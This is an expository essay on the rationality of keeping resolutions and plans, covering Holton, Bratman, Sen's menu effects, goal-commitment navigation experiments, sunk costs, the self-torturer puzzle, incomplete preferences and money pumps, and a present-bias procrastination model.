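The accounts so far treat temptation mainly as a change in what an agent wants or prefers. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks it often changes her beliefs as well. After a drink, the woman may sincerely judge that a few more would do no harm and that tomorrow's meeting isn't very important. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), he argues from empirical findings that these changes of belief need not be irrational. This makes resistance harder to justify, because by stopping she seems to act against what she now believes is best.

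His solution is that she should not reconsider either what to do or what it would be best to do. Her judgement would change if she reconsidered, but while she doesn't, it remains what it was before the party. So when she stops, she isn't acting against any judgement she holds. This answers the objection about present reasons better than Gauthier or Bratman can, because she doesn't have to put an earlier or later judgement above her present one.

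In lecture notes on the subject, Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, separates two things that are easy to confuse. It is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should revise it, and then not revise it. But it need not be irrational to leave a resolution alone, even if one would have revised it on reconsidering. He also distinguishes two principles about forming intentions:

- *Weak link:* I shouldn't form an intention if I believe that, when the time comes, I should reconsider and revise it.
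- *Strong link:* I shouldn't form an intention if I believe that, were I to reconsider it when the time comes, I should revise it.

The strong principle would rule out most resolutions against temptation. Holton rejects it with the case of an officer defending a ship against an attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With time to calculate, the officer could find the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. But more attacks are likely, so the officer decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes, and turns to other threats. If the officer reconsidered at that moment, a single missile would be the better choice. It was still sensible to decide on the barrage, and it is sensible not to reconsider.

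The case refutes the strong principle, but it differs from temptation because the officer avoids reconsidering to save time. The woman at the party has all evening to think, so her reason for not reconsidering must be that she would think badly. Holton's view is consistent here with Bratman's exception for agents with a special reason to distrust their judgement. Someone who knows what one drink does to her can recognize such a reason before the party and make her resolution because of it.

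Holton is more sympathetic than Bratman to drinking the toxin. He accepts that people may be unable to form the intention, but denies that this shows it would be irrational, and he asks how we would bring up children in a world with many toxin cases. We already teach them not to reconsider once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. But breaking a promise usually lets somebody down, and nobody is relying on the man to drink. He would also have to go hours without noticing that he no longer has anything to gain, which is much harder than not recalculating the position of an enemy ship.

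Holton thinks a resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention meant to keep temptation from undermining the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that having separate reasons for the second intention doesn't help, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. These objections concern whether resolutions work, not whether keeping one is rational. Holton's reply would draw on his view that people keep resolutions by effort, using a capacity that tires like a muscle. He is inclined to think this capacity is distinct from the one people use for other mental work, such as deliberating. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that it is clear what this distinction means or what evidence would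 show it.

Someone who never reconsiders a decision can also still be tempted into breaking it. Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* describes people who break a decision without taking it back. Someone who has decided not to drink on weekday evenings may tell himself that a small glass of wine isn't really drinking, and sincerely think that he is keeping his decision. Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton overlook such cases because they concentrate on decisions that determine exactly what the agent must do. The woman at the party can more easily tell whether she is keeping to her plan, because it limits her to one drink. But if the host keeps topping up her glass, she may go home very drunk and still believe that she stuck to it.

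## Why can an agent that follows a plan look irrational to an observer?

The woman at the party wants a second drink very much but refuses it because she is keeping to her plan. A guest who sees her refuse, and doesn't know about the plan, will probably conclude that she doesn't want one.

The economic theory of *revealed preference* rests on inferences like the guest's. It treats choices as evidence of a ranking. If someone takes x when she could have had y, economists infer that she ranks x at least as high as y. To check whether she has a stable ranking, they look for choices that no ranking could produce. One test is *contraction consistency*, which requires that if she picks x from a menu, she also picks x from any shorter version of that menu that still contains it. For example, a diner who orders the salmon should still order it after the soup runs out.

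### When the menu changes the choice

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes sensible people who fail this test. A polite guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one:

C({nothing, apple}) = nothing
C({nothing, apple, second apple}) = apple

In one of Sen's examples, a woman takes an apple when there are two but not when there is only one, because she doesn't want to take the last one. Her choices can look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know this, since removing the second apple should not have changed her choice. In another example, a man accepts an invitation to tea from someone he barely knows. He would have stayed at home if the host had also offered cocaine, because he would have learned something about the host from the offer. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set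 of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

A plan can have the same effect. Suppose the theatregoer has decided on a play she values at 10. The piano concert she turned down then gets a better soloist, and she would value it at 11 if she thought about it again. The change is too small to make her reconsider, so she goes to the play. But if a famous quartet were also in town, she would reconsider. She would find that the quartet was playing too far away, notice that the concert was now better than the play, and go to the concert. She picks the play from {play, concert} and the concert from {play, concert, quartet}, which is the same pattern as the apples. Her ranking and her habit of ignoring small changes are the same in both cases, and the habit may be a good one because reconsidering takes effort.

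Defenders of the test reply that Sen describes the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and once the observer lists them separately the conflict disappears. The same reply works for the theatregoer if "the concert, with the question reopened" counts as a separate option. But an observer who may divide options as finely as he likes can make any choices consistent, so he needs something besides the agent's choices to decide which differences matter to her.

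### The restaurant experiments

These examples show that a sensible agent could fail the test. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether people commit themselves, unprompted, in ways that maximizing would not predict. Fifty students in China moved a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid. Each map had two restaurants equally far from the start, and the students had to reach either one quickly and in as few steps as possible. The researchers told them that each move had a 10% chance of going wrong and pushing the character into a nearby square, but never mentioned intentions or commitment.

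In the first nine rounds, these pushes were random. In the tenth, the program waited for the first move that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, and then pushed it the opposite way. If both restaurants had been six steps away, the one the student was heading for was now seven steps away and the other five. Nobody reported noticing anything unusual about this push, and 35 of the 50 students still went to the original restaurant.

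For comparison, the researchers ran a model that chooses moves by their expected reward, with some random error to imitate human slips. It never went back to the original restaurant in 50 runs. Some of the random pushes had similar effects, and a later experiment, with 20 new participants and barriers on the map, ended with a push to a point equally far from both restaurants:

| Effect of the push | People who kept to the original restaurant | Model runs that did |
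|---|---|---|
| Nearer the other (deliberate) | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Nearer the other (random) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Equally far from both (random) | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Equally far from both (deliberate, with barriers) | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Only the top two rows show people taking a longer route than they needed to. In the other two, the restaurants were equally good choices, so people who returned to the original one lost nothing. The model went to each about half the time because it has no record of where it was going before.

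The maps with barriers also tested whether people would give up options. At certain crossroads, one path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally short for someone who knew where she was going, and the model favored neither. People took the single-destination path 43% of the time when they started at the crossroads, 65% when they reached it after two steps, about 86% after four, and about 80% after six.

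A preregistered replication with online participants found the same reversal. After four steps, 64% took the single-destination path. At the start, before people had had time to decide, only 34% did, and most preferred to keep both restaurants available. The preference disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths left both options open, which rules out that people just liked the shape of one path.

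In the last experiment, which resembled Pac-Man, two targets were always on the screen, and whenever the player reached one, a new one appeared somewhere else. If the old and new targets were equally far away, people chose the old one somewhat more than half the time. They also set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new one. They seem to have settled on it while they were still heading for the previous target. But this commitment was weak. People chose an old target that was five steps farther away than the new one in only 17% of rounds, compared with 4% for a new target that was five steps farther away than the old one.

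### A mistake, or a good habit in the wrong place?

Judged by their instructions, the 35 students made a mistake and took two extra steps. Cheng and colleagues ask whether such behaviour is a "bug" in the human mind or a "feature" with a useful function.

The first nine rounds somewhat support the second answer. Across the 50 students' 450 rounds, a random push left the original restaurant farther away than the other only 14 times. Continuing to the original restaurant added about two steps each time, so a player who always ignored pushes would have wasted about 28 steps in 450 rounds. Ignoring pushes therefore worked very well in this game until the researchers arranged a case in which it failed.

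Bratman defends such habits except when changing course is obviously worth the trouble. The open grid had only two restaurants, and a glance would have shown which was nearer. If the students saw which was nearer and carried on anyway, the exception applies and they were wrong to continue. If they never compared the distances, they may have been following a reasonable habit. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

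Saving mental effort can't be the whole explanation. Recognizing that a path leads to only one restaurant takes more thought than picking a path at random, yet people went out of their way to take it. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study by Chu and Schulz that used very simple cartoon choices, such as whether to help a hungry kitten or a lost one. Adults and children as young as four tended to stay with the kitten they had chosen, even after helping it became harder than helping the other.

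The researchers suspect that people commit themselves partly to make their actions easy to read. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, turned this idea into a model of an agent that imagines someone watching it. The agent begins by pursuing both goals. It also works out which goal an observer would attribute to it, and commits once one goal looks sufficiently more likely than the other. From then on it ignores the other goal and maximizes

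reward for reaching the goal + α × clarity of the next position

Clarity is the probability that the agent would move to that position given its committed goal, divided by the sum of the probabilities that it would move there under each possible goal. If an agent would take the open path with probability 0.5 whichever of the two restaurants it wanted, the clarity of that path is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A path that the agent would take only if it wanted the committed restaurant has a clarity of 1. The weight α determines how much the agent cares about clarity.

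The model reproduced the growing preference for single-destination paths, but the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to that pattern. More impressively, the model returned to its original restaurant after 90% of deliberate pushes with the same settings, close to the human figure of 95%. The researchers also asked 60 people to watch recorded paths and guess the destination. After eight steps, viewers of human paths gave the true destination an average probability of 73%, against 66% for viewers of the maximizing model's paths. So the destination of a committed path is easier to guess, though this doesn't show that people commit for that reason.

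A more direct test is to vary who is present. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the first experiment with 50 new participants in each of four settings:

| Setting | Kept to the original goal after the deliberate push |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Playing beside a program they took for another person | 88% |
| Playing beside another person | 92% |
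| Playing alone, with someone in the room reading a book | 86% |

The 56% is lower than the 70% in the original study, but samples of 50 can easily differ by that much. The increase when another person was present is much larger, even though the reader in the last setting took no part in the game and wasn't watching the screen. This fits the view that people don't like to be seen abandoning a goal. But more than half of those who were alone also persisted. The researchers think that people learn the habit among others and keep it when they are alone. This is plausible, although someone alone in a laboratory may also assume that the experimenters will look at the results.

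People also persist too long when they can put a goal aside without losing their progress. In a card game described in Aenugu's thesis, *Building agency* (2027), players collected sets of seven matching tokens. They scored only for complete sets, but they could switch between sets at any time and keep their tokens. Each set's chance of yielding a token changed from one block of rounds to the next. Suppose a player has five tokens from a set that now has a 20% chance of yielding a token each round, and two from a set with an 80% chance. Finishing the fuller set would take an average of 2 / 0.2 = 10 more rounds, and finishing the other would take 5 / 0.8 = 6.25, so she should switch. When the fullest set was not the best choice for the future, players picked the fullest set more often. They completed fewer sets than a program designed to look ahead.

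Aenugu explains this by *goal momentum*, a value that depends on how much progress a person has made and how quickly. Progress and speed together give a quick estimate of how long a goal will take to finish, and Aenugu argues that persisting in this way may be optimal under some conditions. The estimate becomes inaccurate when progress suddenly slows, as it did whenever a new block began. Persisting this way may therefore serve people better where conditions change slowly than it did in the game.

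### Costs already paid

The card players' tokens kept their value if the players switched, but an agent who abandons a plan often gets nothing for what she has already put into it. A cost is *sunk* if nothing she does now can recover it. Economics textbooks teach that letting sunk costs influence a decision is a fallacy.

Suppose that after four weeks and 60 pages, another publisher offers the translator a novel of 240 pages that she would enjoy slightly more. Her present publisher would release her without complaint, and either book would take 16 more weeks and bring in the same money from now on. If she turns the offer down because of the four weeks she has already spent, she seems to commit the fallacy. (If the new novel had 300 pages, the 60 finished pages would be a perfectly good reason to stay, because she would have less left to do.)

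Thomas Kelly defends some choices of this kind in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), his main idea is that an action's value depends partly on what happens later, so a present action can redeem a past one. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) gives Kelly's example of someone who prefers that other people's sacrifices not be in vain. The native speaker may have given up several weekends to help with the dialect words. The translator can't give those weekends back, but can still decide whether they contribute to a published book.

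According to Crooked Timber, Kelly is less interested in defending the honouring of sunk costs than in defending actions that people usually describe that way. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* makes this distinction explicit by accepting that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but arguing that a past investment isn't sunk if the agent can still change what it contributes to her life as someone who pursues goals over time. On this view, the translator may also care about what becomes of her own four weeks. The dispute with the textbooks is then mostly about which costs count as sunk.

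However, a wish to save past sacrifices from being pointless can lead to new ones that are just as pointless. If the book is going badly and the native speaker gives up more weekends, the translator has more sacrifices to redeem but no better chance of redeeming them. That wish is a good reason to continue only if the project has a realistic chance of success, and even then the agent has to weigh it against other uses of her time.

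Doody (2019) defends honouring some sunk costs because he thinks the desire to tell a flattering story about oneself can also be a reason to carry on with a project. If the translator gave up the novel, she would reveal that her earlier choice had turned out badly, which might make her look like a less desirable teammate. Doody calls this kind of bad luck over time *diachronic misfortune* and thinks it is reasonable to want to hide it. His account fits the navigation results better than Kelly's does. A player whom the game had pushed off course had no one's sacrifices to redeem, but players persisted more when someone else was in the room.

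A person can also use a tendency of her own that she would not defend. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that someone who knows she honours sunk costs can buy a ticket on Friday to make herself more likely to go to a concert on Saturday. She can also show the ticket to a doubtful friend as evidence that she will be there. Once spent, the money gives her no reason to go, but buying the ticket may still have been sensible.

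Someone who sees the translator turn down the better book can't tell which of these reasons she has, or whether she has made a mistake. He could learn more by seeing what she does in other circumstances. If she would switch as long as nobody heard about it, she cares about her reputation. If she would have switched had the native speaker charged for her time, she is more likely to be thinking of the sacrifice.

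### What commitment does to an observer's inference

Psychologists and computer scientists have built models of how one agent works out what another wants. Many assume that the agent being observed chooses roughly the best means to its goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a typical version, in which the probability of an action a, given a goal g and a belief b about the situation, is

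P(a | b, g) = exp(−β × Q(b, a)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(b, a′))

Q(b, a) is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after doing a, and the sum runs over every available action a′. When β is large, the agent nearly always chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost, and when β is close to zero, it acts almost at random. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. Because the model allows for false beliefs, an observer can explain a detour by supposing that the agent didn't know about a shortcut. But the model can't represent an agent that knows about the shortcut and ignores it because it has already committed to a plan.

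Such an observer will overestimate how much a committed agent wants its goal. Cheng and colleagues (2023) recount that even infants infer how much someone values an object from the effort she makes to get it. Suppose an observer sees a player walk seven steps to restaurant A when B was five steps away, and subtracts 1 from a restaurant's value for each step. If the observer assumes the player never makes mistakes, the observer will conclude that A is worth at least 2 more to her than B.

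Allowing for mistakes changes this only a little. Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the player likes the restaurants equally or that she values A 4 more than B. With β = 1 and a single choice between the two restaurants, she would go to A with probability 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 in the first case and about 0.88 in the second. After seeing her go to A, the observer is 88% confident that she strongly prefers it, even though the player in the experiment had no reason to prefer either restaurant.

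The observer does better if he also considers that she might like both equally but be committed to A. Suppose he gives all three hypotheses the same initial probability and expects a committed player to continue 70% of the time, as the students did. After seeing her go to A, he should assign a probability of about 52% to a strong preference and about 41% to commitment, so one trip barely distinguishes the two. A new round would distinguish them much better. If A started one step farther away than B, a player who strongly preferred A would probably still choose it, while one who had only been committed to it would have no reason to.

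Commitment can make an agent's destination easier to infer. When Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave the recorded paths to a model observer of this kind, it identified the final destination sooner from human paths than from the maximizing model's. An observer can therefore predict well where a committed agent will go next, even if he misjudges how much it wants to get there. That misjudgment will lead him to errors later, when he uses the supposed preference to predict a new choice or to decide what to offer the agent instead.

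Observers can also misread an agent's goal when it has planned badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a maze that wants a blue gem behind several locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, without realizing that it should have collected two more keys first. Now it can't reach the gem. An observer who assumes that agents choose good plans would conclude that the agent wanted something else.

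Their model instead assumes that the agent plans only partway. It searches for a route until it has examined a certain number of positions, a limit that varies at random, and then sets off towards the most promising position it has found. It follows this partial plan without further thought until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then it plans again. In simplified form, the observer calculates

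P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(plans | goal) × P(actions | plans)

where the sum runs over the sequences of partial plans that the agent might have made. A wasted key can then be good evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, since someone who wanted it and hadn't looked far ahead might well have used the key that way.

There are too many possible plans to check them all, so the researchers' program keeps a limited set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. It extends a guess only when the agent has acted beyond the end of that partial plan. It drops guesses that fit the agent's actions badly, and sometimes tries a different goal or a new plan from the point where a guess went wrong. In experiments that included failed plans and backtracking, the program inferred goals more accurately than a standard method that assumes noisy maximizing, often with far less computation.

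This model is closer to Bratman's picture, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe its partial plans as intentions. Its agent makes a new plan when something unexpected happens but keeps the same goal, so it would return to the original restaurant after a push, as most of the students did. Because the agent's goal is fixed, the model can't represent an agent that gives up one goal for another. An observer using it to interpret the translator's switch between novels would have to find a single goal that explained both days.

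More recent work tries to infer more of the plan's structure. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for robots to learn a task from a few demonstrations. It treats the demonstrator as a planner with limited ability to choose steps and carry out movements, and expresses her intent as a short computer program. The program can include intermediate goals, rules about the order of steps, and constraints on where things go, so it can represent much of what this report calls an action structure and some schedule conditions. Order is especially easy to misread. If someone setting a table puts down the forks before the knives, she may care about the order, or she may just have had to start somewhere. If she did it the other way round the next day, that would show the order didn't matter.

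## How can a series of acceptable choices defeat a purpose?

When an agent ends up badly, there may be no single moment when it went wrong, although observers usually look for one. A smoker who wants to stay healthy can think, each time, that one more cigarette will make no real difference. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that people often face situations of this kind, in which repeating an act does serious harm although no single repetition does.

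### The self-torturer

The best-known example is in Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating), and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he can try all of them. He then goes back to the setting he was at and decides whether to move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently move down.

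Each week he has good reason to accept, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But if he always accepts, he ends up in agony with $10 million, and he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. So whichever setting he stops at, he would rather have a different one.

The standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow loops, so it implies that he is wrong about at least one step. Budolfson (2024) sets out this answer in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Money becomes less valuable to the man as he gets richer, while the pain keeps growing. Suppose the first payment is worth 9.99 units to him, each later payment is worth 0.01 less than the one before, and each step adds 6 units of pain. The 400th payment is worth exactly 6 units and later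 ones are worth less, so he should stop at setting 399 or 400, where he is 798 units better off than at the start. At setting 1,000 he is 1,005 units worse off than at the start. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

It may seem odd to count 6 units of pain for a step he can't feel. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest having him describe each setting many times. If he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, he has evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They add that the puzzle would remain even if he could just barely feel each step, because a slight increase in pain still seems worth accepting for so much money.

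Tenenbaum and Raffman's main objection concerns single choices. In their example, Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at which the self-torturer should stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It would be strange for Barry to refuse, so Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good theory must tell the self-torturer to stop before the end but let him accept any single step if it were the only one offered.

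Barry's case doesn't quite refute the standard theory, because he hasn't already earned a fortune, so the money is worth more to him than to someone who has. Budolfson describes a version that avoids this problem. The agent starts at the best setting, with all the money and pain that go with it, and can move up once. In the figures above, moving from 400 to 401 would bring him 5.99 units of money and 6 of pain, a net loss of 0.01. Many people would still think it reasonable to take the $10,000, and a defender of the standard theory has to say that they are mistaken.

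### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the puzzle to the kind of purposes the man has. He wants a life relatively free of pain and a good deal of money, but neither purpose has a precise point at which it succeeds or fails. They call such purposes *vague projects* and think most projects are vague in this way.

Writing a good book is another example. One Sunday afternoon, a writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to her book, though she would have preferred to read another article. Looking back, she realizes that she would have finished the book even if she had read the article. But if she had kept reading every time she preferred to, she would not have finished it. The project therefore requires her to work often enough, but not at any particular moment. It also permits her to work when something else would be better, judged in isolation.

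On this view, a pattern of conduct can be irrational even though none of the acts in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". They contrast it with the case of a man who needs to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven shops. Once he has passed six, he has to stop at the seventh, so walking past it is a mistake. A vague project has no such point at which the agent has to act.

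The translator has both kinds of purpose. Writing good prose is a vague project, and no single hour of revision decides whether she achieves it. Her target of 300 pages is more like the milk. She has no weeks to spare, so skipping one would leave her short of the target, even though it may not matter to the quality of her prose.

The self-torturer, then, is rational if he stops at any setting that leaves him with enough money and not too much pain. He doesn't need a special reason to stop at that setting rather than the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine an amnesiac who faces the same choices but each time forgets the earlier ones and doesn't expect any others. He too ends up in agony, but he doesn't seem irrational, because he never knew that his choices formed a series.

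Bratman's answer relies on a plan. Suppose the man decides in advance to stop at setting 25. When he gets there he would like to go on, but he expects that if he abandons the plan he will continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it, so he should stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect that. If he goes on to 26 and stops there, he is $10,000 richer and can't feel the difference, so it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

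They seem right about setting 26 but are less convincing on how people stop without a plan. Their example is someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web and stops in time to finish it. Many people don't stop in time, and someone who knows he is one of them has good reason to choose a stopping point in advance. That makes the plan a useful tool for him, but rationality doesn't demand it of everyone. Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer, who has never lived with that much pain or money, could choose a sensible stopping point at the outset. The self-torturer would have to learn as he went along, but a plan he can revise gives him more chances to talk himself into another step.

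In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson suspects that the puzzle is a version of the sorites paradox, which arises for almost any vague word. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing them all does. If vague projects are only more examples of this paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of choice. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

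One of their cases doesn't seem to depend on a blurred boundary. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes, and the chance that at least one causes cancer is about 95%. Every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same small risk, so if one is worth smoking, they all are. The standard theory appears to allow only smoking always or never, but smoking a few and then quitting seems quite reasonable. A defender can reply that if one cigarette is worth a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer, then 292,000 of them are worth nearly three times as much as avoiding cancer. A smoker who denies this has probably been treating the small risk of each cigarette as zero.

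In *Choosing Well*, Chrisoula Andreou accepts that preferences can rationally form a loop. As Budolfson explains, she adds that agents also sort outcomes into categories, such as fantastic and terrible, and that it is irrational to choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. The self-torturer should therefore stop at a fantastic setting even though he prefers the next one up. Andreou thinks his mistake is ending up with a needlessly bad outcome. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is his pattern of choices, and on the standard theory, it is wanting to go past the best setting.

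Budolfson points out that an ordinary ranking with a peak would produce the same categories, because the settings around the peak would be the fantastic ones. So the categories alone don't favour Andreou's view. Much depends on whether someone can reasonably want to go one step past a setting they know is the best.

### Options that cannot be ranked

An agent can defeat its own purposes in just two choices if it can't rank its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), which Andreou wrote, takes an example from John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that he can't rank them. Abraham has three possible outcomes:

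- *A:* he refuses to set out, and Isaac lives
- *B:* he obeys, and Isaac dies
- *A-minus:* he turns back at the foot of the mountain, and Isaac lives but no longer trusts him

A is clearly better than A-minus, but Abraham can't rank B against either. He may therefore set out, giving up A for B, and then turn back, giving up B for A-minus. Each decision seems permissible, yet he ends up with A-minus when he could have kept A by staying at home.

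This couldn't happen if A and B were equally good, because then any loss would make A-minus worse than B. *There Are No Coherence Theorems* tests for indifference by adding a small improvement to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. The essay calls this a *preferential gap*, and says an agent with such gaps has *incomplete* preferences.

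A trader could try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg and the dollar. It swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. A series of trades like this is called a *money pump*. The usual example involves preferences that form a loop. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. Starting with C and $100, Alex trades for B, then A, then C again, and is left with the same computer and $97. Alex prefers making each trade to refusing it. The egg's owner has no such preference, and could refuse either of its trades without giving up anything it prefers.

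The agent can therefore protect itself by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, this rule excludes the egg alone, so it keeps the album. The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires giving up something one prefers at the time, as the woman at the party does when she stops at one drink. The rule avoids this objection here because the agent never preferred the egg alone to the album.

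The essay argues that this holds generally, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z), it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can either keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, so that the rule excluded B, and C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

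The essay makes this argument because many writers on AI safety have claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, since any other agent would sometimes choose a course that was worse by its own standards. An agent with incomplete preferences can't maximize expected utility. But if the rule protects it from money pumps, it doesn't need to complete its preferences to avoid them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats the same question formally and derives conditions under which such an agent avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

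The rule works only if the agent remembers what it turned down. An agent with no history that is offered just the album and the egg may take either. If it has already given up the egg and the dollar, it must keep the album. An observer who didn't know the history could easily mistake this for inconsistency. The rule is also awkward for time-slice rationality. The agent's memory is a present state of mind, but defenders of the time-slice view still have to explain why an option that is no longer available should matter now.

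### What Broome's account leaves out

Broome's requirement of persistence doesn't rule out what Abraham does, because Abraham reconsiders at the foot of the mountain. Altner uses the case of Paula, who keeps switching between the resistance and her mother, to consider how Broome might fill this gap.

Paula might notice how much time she is wasting, conclude that she ought not to reconsider, and form an intention not to. But if her mother's health then collapsed, this intention would stop her from rethinking just when she should. She might instead intend not to reconsider unless something relevant happened, but she can't list in advance everything that would be relevant. Or she could judge the relevance of each new fact as it came up, but then she would never have settled the question. Altner concludes that Broome needs a further requirement linking new information to the reasons for the original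 decision. Gauthier's test doesn't provide one, because it requires comparing Paula's plan with the other option, and she can't rank the two.

Altner's own requirement implies that Abraham should carry on with the sacrifice, since he could have foreseen when he set out that turning back would damage Isaac's trust. The rule about rejected options implies the same. This is uncomfortable, though anyone who thinks saving Isaac is simply better will think the options can be ranked after all.

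The rule is more lenient than Altner's requirement. It lets the translator switch novels, because the switch leaves her no worse off, and it lets Paula change her mind freely as long as she settles before she loses both chances. But it counts against Larry, who gave up football after spending $200 on equipment. He ended up at home with $200 less, which is worse than staying at home from the outset, an option he had turned down. The $200 is a sunk cost, so it gives him no reason to prefer football. But he doesn't prefer staying at home either, so by keeping to football he gives up nothing he prefers and avoids wasting the money.

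Andreou takes a similar position in the encyclopedia entry. She thinks rationality requires a presumption in favour of earlier intentions only when an agent needs one to avoid defeating itself. Her view seems to explain these cases better than a general duty to persist, because it shows why Larry looks foolish and the translator doesn't.

### What delay costs in a task graph

Procrastinators also make a series of choices that each look acceptable at the time. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren introduced a model in 2014 that measures the resulting loss, and *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) describes it. The model represents a task as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a stage of progress, each arrow is an action with a cost, and no route leads back to an earlier point. The agent has to get from a starting point to a target.

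At each point, the agent compares the remaining routes, but it gives full weight only to the cost of the next step. If a route has steps costing w₁, w₂, …, wₚ, its perceived cost is

w₁ + β × (w₂ + … + wₚ)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β means a stronger *present bias*. The agent takes the first step of the route that looks cheapest, then compares the routes again from its new position. Kleinberg and Oren define the *cost of irrationality* as the total cost of the route the agent actually takes, divided by the cost of the cheapest route.

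In Dementiev and colleagues' example, Bob has to write some reviews between Monday and Friday. He can write them today, or he can spend time online and leave them until tomorrow. Suppose the reviews take 6 hours, each day's delay wastes 2.5 hours, and β is one half. The graph has a point for each day and one for the finished reviews. An arrow costing 6 leads from each day to the finished reviews, and an arrow costing 2.5 leads from each day to the next. On Monday, Bob's choices look like this:

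| Day he writes the reviews | Real cost in hours | Perceived cost on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 8.5 | 2.5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5 |
| Wednesday | 11 | 2.5 + ½ × 8.5 = 6.75 |
| Thursday | 13.5 | 2.5 + ½ × 11 = 8 |
| Friday | 16 | 2.5 + ½ × 13.5 = 9.25 |

Tuesday looks best, so he puts the reviews off and sincerely plans to write them the next day. But on Tuesday he faces the same comparison, and Wednesday looks best. He finally writes them on Friday, which on Monday he thought was the worst of his options. He spends 16 hours instead of 6, so the cost of irrationality is 16 / 6, or about 2.7.

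Small differences in the costs can greatly change the result. If each delay wasted 3 hours, writing now and waiting a day would both have a perceived cost of 6, and Bob might spend anything from 6 to 18 hours, depending on how he broke the ties. Dementiev and colleagues suggest that he toss a coin each day. He then has an even chance of finishing on Monday and a one-in-sixteen chance of waiting until Friday, and he spends 8.8 hours on average. In larger graphs, the number of possible total costs can grow exponentially with the number of points.

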